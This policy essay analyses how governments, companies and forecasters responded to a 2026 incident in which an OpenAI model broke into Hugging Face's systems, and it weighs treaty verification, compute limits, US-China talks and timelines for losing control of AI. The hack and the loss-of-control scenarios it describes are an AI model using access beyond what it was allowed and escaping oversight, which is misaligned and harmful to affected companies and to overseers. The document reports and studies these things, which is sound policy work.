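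The attorneys general acted fastest, and none of their actions required a new law. Thirteen days after the announcement, fifteen of them told OpenAI to keep its records and said that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general then demanded documents about the hack. California's opened an investigation in early September and later issued a subpoena in an investigation into several "incidents".

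Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks existing cybersecurity laws are probably enough to govern AI (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*). His opinion deserves some weight because his company was the victim of the attack. He has also been firm with OpenAI, calling for "radical transparency" afterward (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). The attorneys general acted quickly, which supports his view that existing laws are enough.

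But existing law has two gaps. The main American hacking statute is aimed at people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. More importantly, courts and prosecutors act after the damage. That works for a break-in, because the company can recover and claim compensation, but not for a permanent loss of control. Delangue's view therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks the July hack is about as bad as AI incidents will get.

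Klonick's concern about the wrong fixes applies better to the White House accord. On 29 September President Trump brought together the leaders of the largest American AI companies, and six firms signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Sundar Pichai signed for Google. The signatories agreed that developers should have four layers of protection, which Mascellino sets out:

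- controls on what models can do and how they behave, including controls to stop them from hacking into systems by accident
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

The accord is a sensible description of good management, and its words about accidental hacking come from the summer's incidents. But it has no penalties and sets no limit on what companies may build. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that governments might one day turn these measures into law.

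A White House task force on superintelligence was also at work in October, but it cannot make law. The Star reported that Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

Congress passed no law restricting AI in 2026. Its Republican leaders had concentrated on promoting the technology (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. They are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced systems, strengthen consumer protection and settle when companies are liable for harm (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). Senior Democrats repeated their demands in late November after Axios described safety alarms inside AI companies (Mills, *The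 flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence.

The companies are no longer the main obstacle to legislation, at least in public. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly and strengthen the rules as they learn. Amodei wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, limits how fast AI can improve itself, and controls the overall pace of development. These measures are close to what many safety researchers have asked for.

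Even if the Democrats win a majority, they will need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes to pass it, because Trump has resisted new safety rules and overriding his veto would take two thirds of both chambers. Trump might agree only if the law overrides stricter state laws, which the White House and its allies in Congress have repeatedly sought. Amodei asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed. A weak federal law that cancelled the ones in California, New York and Illinois would look like action but could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

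### Public support came first

Pichai's argument assumes that people will demand protection as the danger becomes clear. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll that suggests they do. In the poll, 91% of Americans thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI, and more than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

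Most Americans wanted AI regulation long before the July hacks, so the hacks may not explain these results. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower progress, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules. Gallup's question was harder to agree to because it mentioned a drawback of regulation, so the difference between 80% and 91% may reflect only the wording.

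"Guardrails" can also mean very different policies. A parent who wants age limits on chatbots and a senator who wants to ban superintelligence would both say they support them. A more useful question for the response argument would name a particular measure and what people would give up for it, such as whether they would support a two-year delay in better medical AI in return for independent testing of every frontier model.

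Congress did not act in 2025, despite a large majority in favour of AI laws, because few people voted on the issue. The incidents may have made the most difference by changing that. Sanders told CNN that AI became a major campaign issue all over the country in the midterm election, and that his colleagues were "beginning to wake up". He is not a neutral observer, and voters had other reasons to punish the president's party, including anger about data centres. But members of both parties have now formed a caucus on AI, which suggests they think voters care about it.

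The Quinnipiac poll also found that 74% of Americans do not trust the leaders of AI companies. The White House accord, the federal government's main response to the incidents, leaves safety largely to those leaders, which is almost the reverse of what the public seems to want.

### Quick, but not yet adequate

The reaction was fast by historical standards. OpenAI paused some of its work immediately and announced a wider pause four weeks after disclosing the hack. The accord followed six weeks later. Even the convention on reporting nuclear accidents took longer after Chernobyl. After less than five months, it is too soon to call the lack of a new law a failure.

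The legal response could still take too long. If Congress passed a testing law in mid-2027 and gave companies about a year to prepare, as New York did, the law would take effect in mid-2028, two years after the hack. By then, more than half of the three-year period for which Christiano estimated a 15% risk would be over. Until the law took effect, the world would depend mainly on the companies' own rules.

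Those rules deal best with the problem that has already occurred. Training a model without internet access makes it much harder for the model to break into another company. But it does not change what the model would do with access, and OpenAI eventually has to connect its models to the world to sell them. Shah had described the same habit of adjusting what surrounds a model instead of the model itself. OpenAI says it is also working on the models' behaviour and now asks for stronger evidence of alignment during training, but nobody has shown how much evidence would be enough for a superintelligence.

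The earlier chain of five links, each with an 80% chance of holding, gave a 33% chance of an adequate response. If the warning and its recognition both count as successes, three links remain and the chance rises to 51%. If people have recognised a security problem but not yet the danger of a takeover, only the warning counts and the chance is 41%. Either way, 2026 should make people somewhat more hopeful, unless they had already assumed that a warning would come.

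Events in January should reduce some of the remaining uncertainty. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January, the new Congress meets a few days later, and Anthropic's six-week delay ends the same month. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if the work on security and alignment needs more time. If he did so while OpenAI was releasing another model, Anthropic would give up far more than either company has so far.

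## What states have agreed with one another about advanced AI

A US law on testing AI would not bind a developer in Hangzhou, and American companies cite this gap as a reason to keep going. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Covering every frontier developer therefore requires an agreement between at least the United States and China, and no higher authority can enforce it on either country.

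### The September agreement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May summit created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". That left AI and advanced chips "outside the room", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

On September 24, before his talks with Xi, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But late the next day he announced two agreements with China (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would open a channel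 for communicating about incidents.

The "super intelligence" dialogue between the U.S. and China is not specifically about superintelligence. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had adopted his term. But the Chinese State Council's own announcement mentions only "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

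The incident channel could help if an American company's model escaped and broke into a Chinese electricity company. Beijing might mistake this for an American attack and retaliate unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened. The channel might prevent a war, but it would not keep the model from escaping.

The United States and China have published very little about how their incident channel would work. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not say what counts as an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

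Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a channel through which either country *can* warn the other. Neither seems to have a duty to use it, whereas the convention that followed Chernobyl at least made reporting compulsory. A government that admits to an escape also shows its rival how capable its models are and how poorly it contains them, so it has some reason to keep quiet.

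### Has the dialogue met?

The White House promised a "next" exchange, which suggests that it counted the September talks as the first. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before the summit, and the Chinese side called the exchanges candid and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that they met for only an hour and Trump also wanted to talk about trade, American farmers,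 Iran's nuclear programme and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

The dialogue took place on schedule if that conversation counts. But as of early December, neither government appears to have announced a session for specialists from both countries to compare how they test models. Such a session would matter more for safety, because two presidents cannot work out in part of an hour how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

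### "Minimum guardrails" and military decisions

In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). But Trump soon told NBC that both leaders thought guardrails were good, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. in *Trump* (2026), which cites Reuters. Some outlets, including BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), nevertheless reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails".

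The next day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails (RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026)). Eight weeks earlier, he had opposed guardrails. The change gives his officials permission to negotiate, which they lacked in September. The two leaders have not yet agreed on what the guardrails will be.

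Bessent considered another result more important. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he limited the rule to "major military actions", which is much narrower because most military decisions are minor. Either version would go further than the November 2024 understanding, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

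"Involved" is also vague. A general who studies a plan for an hour is involved in the decision, and so is an officer who approves a target every few seconds because a computer recommends it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even a strict version would cover only what armed forces do with AI on purpose, so an AI takeover that began inside a company's data centre would not violate it.

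None of the joint measures binds anybody in law. The American rule on chips does, and China has so far only drafted its new export controls:

| Measure | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | 25 September | Nobody; both governments promised to exchange views |
| Incident channel | 25 September | Nobody, as far as either government has said |
| Joint guardrails | 19–20 November | Nobody; the two countries have yet to write them |
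| Humans in military decisions | 19 November | Nobody in law; Bessent described an understanding between the leaders |
| American rule on chips in overseas data centres | In force 19 November | Companies that supply the chips |
| China's export controls on AI technology | Draft of 16 October, not yet adopted | Chinese exporters, once a final version takes effect; until then they must register exports of the listed technologies |

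### Export controls in the same weeks

The American chip rule took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips abroad because they could not import them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that suppliers now need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against these models.

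China's draft covers 23 technologies, including some for AI models, agents and computing clusters. It would limit which models Chinese companies can deploy abroad, though foreigners could still use the restricted ones through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse, so it is partly a safety measure. It exempts technology already public, including models anybody can download, which are the hardest to recall if they turn out to be dangerous.

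These export controls are evidence against the argument that the world will coordinate as AI risks become concrete, but weaker evidence than they first appear, because rivals can compete and still limit a shared danger. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, including in years when the superpowers signed arms treaties.

Chip controls might make the race safer by giving the leader more time for precautions. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when every team's ability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If controls widen the lead to 0.4, the risk falls to 20%. But a bigger lead is not enough if the controls also make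 the rivals resent each other more. If enmity rises to 0.8, the risk increases to 50%. Nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing, so the model can't show whether the controls help.

The controls also affect whether a later agreement could work. A few companies outside China make nearly all the most advanced chips, which makes the chip supply a convenient place for governments to monitor and limit AI. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, because they were trying to build their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind. If they catch up, an agreement will have to cover Chinese chip factories too, and American export licences will matter less.

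### Progress or talk?

Analysts disagree partly because they judge the talks by different standards. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts acknowledge that the September summit produced no breakthrough but value its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. After the May meeting, a centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust before they turn to AI and chips.

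Sarah Kreps, one of the sceptics and director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the two countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

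Officials in Trump's government also set limits on how far the talks can go. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

Both assessments can be right. The talks have made an accidental war over AI a little less likely, and they give officials somewhere to negotiate if either government becomes more frightened. But neither country has yet agreed to slow down or give up anything. Chen's plan to start with easy subjects is sensible if there are many years to build trust, but much less so if most of the danger lies in the next three.

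### Summits and the United Nations

Governments first met to discuss the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was almost three years before the Hugging Face hack.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to agreeing on a limit. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union, but not China, promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the following meeting. Governments produced no common thresholds at that meeting, in Paris in February 2025, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even the general closing statement. The organisers had also stopped calling these meetings safety summits, with Paris hosting an "AI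 Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026.

The United Nations has created two permanent bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can issue binding rules, and the General Assembly excluded military AI from their work. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. In September, the Security Council heard about the danger of AI directly from the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

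The most thorough scientific assessment that governments have commissioned is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts wrote. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report concludes that existing systems lack the abilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own for longer. The experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is in the future.

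They published this judgement in February, five months before the hack. The hack does not contradict it, because OpenAI regained control, but "existing systems" should not be read as including the models of December. The experts also described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may adopt measures that do not work, and one that waits for stronger evidence may act too late. The United States declined to support the report.

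Some binding international rules on AI exist. The EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries, and the Council of Europe opened the first AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not require countries to apply it to national defence. No international rule limits how capable an AI system may be.

### Calls for a binding limit

More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited AI behaviors and uses, and to enforce the agreement. Less than a month before the deadline, the understanding on military decisions is the closest the United States and China have come to a red line. Trump and Xi will have one more chance to discuss it if they meet as planned at the G20 summit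 in Miami in mid-December.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published the following month, calls for a simpler and more drastic measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Its signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. An enforceable ban would need a way to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it, and the statement does not provide one.

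In November 2025, researchers at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times the upper limit. People could keep using current AI that is safe. The researchers thought the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but admitted that the political will did not exist.

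### What a working limit would need

A threshold must use something that rivals can measure in the same way. Computation is easier to count than intelligence, and governments already use it. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. A developer that crosses either threshold takes on extra duties but may continue, so these are not limits in the draft treaty's sense. OpenAI's suggestion to measure how well a model predicts text has not led to an agreed standard either.

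A fixed limit on computation also weakens as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of five each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would originally have taken 125 times as many. For this reason the draft treaty also bans research that brings superintelligence closer. This is its most intrusive part, because inspectors would have to monitor scientists as well as count chips.

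Verification starts with the chips. One of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Reaching the draft treaty's limit would take:

- about five years with 16 chips
- about a month with 1,000 chips
- about seven hours with 100,000 chips, as in a large modern data centre

These times are why the draft would make owners of more than 16 such chips, or their equivalent, register them and keep them in monitored buildings. Inspectors would have years to find a small hidden cluster. But a government that expelled inspectors from a large data centre could break the limit before other countries had decided what to do. An agreement would therefore need either a way to block unauthorised training on the chips or enough physical control over them to stop a training run within hours.

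Inspectors could make training harder by restricting the connections between chips. Conventional training needs very fast links across thousands of chips, while models can answer customers' questions using smaller groups of chips. But in reinforcement learning, models spend much of their time generating answers, so some of the training resembles ordinary use. Methods that work for 2023-style training may therefore miss some of the training that most worries Paul Christiano.

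Parts of a system for verifying agreements on advanced AI already exist. Export officials keep records of chip sales, satellites can photograph large data centres, and Nvidia has developed optional software that can show where its chips are. But no international inspectorate can enter a data centre in the United States or China to check what the chips are doing. Inspectors would also need a way to do this without learning a company's trade secrets or a government's military secrets, and engineers have only begun to work out how.

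Penalties would have to outweigh what a country expects to gain by cheating. If a cheater has a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than four times as large as the gain. For superintelligence, the gain could include military dominance, which might make the country too powerful to punish. Penalties could then deter cheating only if other countries discovered the cheating before the work was finished. Yudkowsky would reply that building superintelligence kills its owner too, so there is nothing to gain. If all the governments involved believed this, they would need few penalties but would still need inspections in case one of them changed its mind.

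The United States and China have no agreement that penalizes dangerous AI development. Denying access to chips is the strongest tool available, but the United States already denies China the best chips to preserve its own lead, so China would have less to lose by breaking a later agreement. The United States could offer to restore access in return for inspections, but that offer will become less attractive as China's own chips improve.

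## Why short and long time horizons give different answers

An agreement between the United States and China could take years to negotiate and would then have to hold for decades. Someone might doubt that the world will coordinate within five years but expect it to within fifty. Someone else might expect a quick agreement but doubt that it will last.

### Two groups of forecasters and the next thousand years

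*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Eleven were sceptics from the 2022 forecasting tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were worried AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended many of them.

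For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They finished almost as far apart as they started. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

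This study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and reasonably well off did not count. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes by the year 3023. This set included extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI pushing average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

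| Outcome and period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| A very bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| A very bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| A very bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| A very bad outcome at any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole span, and the sceptics' add up to almost 40%.)

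The top and bottom rows differ in outcome as well as period, so they don't show that the two groups disagreed only about timing. The concerned group's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 is more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate. For a very bad outcome by the same date, it is less than five times as high, partly because the sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone. In percentage points, however, the gap is larger for the very bad outcome, at 27 compared with 20. It shrank to 10 only when the question covered a thousand years, because the sceptics expected most of the risk to come after 2100 and the concerned group expected nearly all of it to come before.

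Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the median sceptic didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics thought the last few per cent of mental tasks and most physical ones would hold AI back. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build AI this powerful by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether because of a coordinated decision, the cost or something else, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

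The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond. One sceptic, comparing humanity to an immune system, said that news of an AI doing something bad would not be enough to justify a higher forecast, because people would then do something about it. This is very close to Pichai's argument. A concerned participant answered that governments usually regulate years after the first problems arise, and that a company may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a larger chance of great wealth.

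Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants what they would believe after warning shots in which AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median concerned participant's fell from about 28% to 17%. The sceptics would have learned that AI was more dangerous, and people worse at controlling it, than they had assumed. The concerned group already expected dangerous AI, so for them the more important change may have been that the world would finally have a reason to act. The evidence for this is thin, because only seven of the concerned group answered, their estimates ranged from 6% to 90%, and most of them had raised their estimates when asked a quicker version of the question.

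Real events had a clearer effect. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public reacted to GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown now seemed more likely.

### How response lag and residual risk add up

In the first section's formula, a response either succeeds completely or fails completely. But even a good response would probably leave some risk, which builds up over time. Suppose AI carries a 2% risk of existential catastrophe each year until the world responds, and 0.2% a year after that.

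If the response comes after five years, the risk by then is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and the risk over a century is 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.998⁹⁵, or 25%. If the response comes after 20 years, the risk is 33% by then and 43% over the century. With no response, the risk over the century is 87%.

The next table adds a more thorough response, which leaves a yearly risk of only 0.02%:

| Response comes after | Yearly risk afterwards | Total over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
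|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2% | 11% | 25% | 88% |
| 20 years | 0.2% | 18% | 43% | 91% |
| 5 years | 0.02% | 10% | 11% | 26% |
| 20 years | 0.02% | 18% | 34% | 45% |

Over ten years, the total risk depends mostly on how soon the response comes. Responding after five years instead of 20 lowers the total by about eight percentage points, while making the world after the response ten times safer lowers it by one point at most. Over a thousand years, a quick response that leaves a yearly risk of 0.2% is hardly better than a slow one, because the remaining risk accumulates for centuries. With these numbers, one year before the response is as dangerous as ten years after it, so if the response comes in year five, the later risk takes another 50 years to contribute as much as the early risk did.

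Hubinger's ten-year figure and Christiano's three-year figure therefore largely reflect how dangerous they think the period before an adequate response is. The figures are very weak evidence about whether humanity could live with advanced AI for centuries.

We can also turn the forecasters' medians for very bad outcomes into rough yearly risks by assuming that, if people are still doing well when a period begins, the risk is the same in each year of that period. For the concerned group, the yearly risk is about 0.56% until 2100, 0.05% in the following century and 0.002% after that. For the sceptics, it is about 0.10%, then 0.14%, then 0.035%. The concerned group seems to expect one dangerous period that decides the long-term outcome, whereas the sceptics expect a low risk that persists. People who share the concerned group's view have most to gain from a quick response, while those who agree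 with the sceptics should care more about institutions that can keep a small risk small for hundreds of years.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

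The report also changed the minds of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the use of AI has by itself sped up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

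Faster research leaves governments less time to respond. If six years of progress at the historical pace separate a clear warning, such as the Hugging Face hack, from a model that nobody can stop, doubling the pace leaves governments three years. If the pace is now double the historical one and doubles again every year, they have about 19 months. Governments adopted a convention five months after Chernobyl, but took 28 months to adopt the Montreal Protocol after the report of the ozone hole.

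A delay in recognising the warning also matters more when the window is short. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the filing for its share sale, the company stated that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its report, thinks Anthropic has already met it. There was room to disagree about whether the threshold had been met even though the company had written it down in advance.

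Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that if the leading company does not solve alignment during the acceleration, then in a substantial share of cases only a pause or severe slowdown within the next six to twelve months would avert a catastrophe. So Jurkovic advises campaigners to try to influence the AI companies and the government of California, and to lobby Congress or the White House for a slowdown if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack occurs in the next six months.

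None of these routes is a treaty, and Eli Lifland thinks a treaty is probably necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, his reply to Amodei's November essay, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down for that long on its own without falling behind. If Jurkovic and Lifland are both right, no measure that can arrive in time is strong enough.

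A quick, weak response can solve this problem by making time for a strong one. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. In the example above, returning research to its historical pace would give governments six years, while Anthropic's six-week postponement adds six weeks at most.

There are good reasons to doubt that the window is so short. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer have usually argued that the hard step is the next one, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that excels at everything, because developers may struggle to collect data in fields outside their own. METR's findings provide no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's growing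 supply of computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project's estimates have also changed a lot. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later revised that figure to 75%. By November, the group thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, but anyone who had planned a response around a single date from these forecasts would have had to change the plan twice in a year.

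Uncertainty about the date does not justify planning for the average. If the window is equally likely to last two years or 20, the average is 11 years. A response that takes five years fits well within that average but would come too late half the time.

### When adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who criticised p(doom) estimates as a basis for policy, make the best-known case for a long window in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is usually slow. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan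 and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators and managers are careful.

If they are right, a ten-year lag might be acceptable, and most of the social response would be ordinary work by courts, insurers, safety engineers and regulators. The sceptical forecasters pictured something similar when they predicted a gap of centuries between powerful AI and AI that runs the world.

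Even a normal technology can do a lot of harm. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor's view, writes that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, and gives American meatpacking and coal mining as examples. In 1907 an explosion at Monongah in West Virginia killed more than 360 miners, but Congress did not give federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines until 1941. A country can survive a 34-year lag in mine safety because nearly everyone survives each explosion and can learn from it. The comparison with earlier technologies is therefore reassuring only if AI accidents stay small and adoption stays slow.

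The AI Futures Project disputes both. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its researchers expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and think the resulting models would overturn any assumption about what AI cannot do. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by the two camps in Asterisk, describes the same disagreement. The *AI 2027* side expects continuous progress that accelerates rapidly once AIs automate AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year.

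Slow adoption gives the least protection inside AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but an AI developer can use its own model the day it finishes training. If a model can become dangerous through research alone, it matters little that the rest of the economy is still using the previous version. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's critics should not read too much into fast technical progress. The companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), warned readers who had accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis is about how society absorbs AI, so a single disappointing or impressive model neither confirms nor refutes it.

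More recently, Narayanan has commented on a chart of how much of its research Anthropic has automated. He argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He cites software engineering, where many teams now let AI write almost all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off, and the teams still need engineers. He expects the same in research, because people will keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task.

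Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is good and essential for keeping control. People do not have to check every task if they oversee the process at enough points. He worries that this oversight could fail if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, and he thinks regulating that would be better than limiting computing power. Although his forecast differs from Lifland's, both regard the automation of AI research as the point where people could lose control. But a company that wants to move faster than its rivals has a reason to remove the bottleneck. Narayanan's confidence about control therefore depends on companies choosing to keep people involved, or on governments requiring them to.

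### Slow change without an alarm

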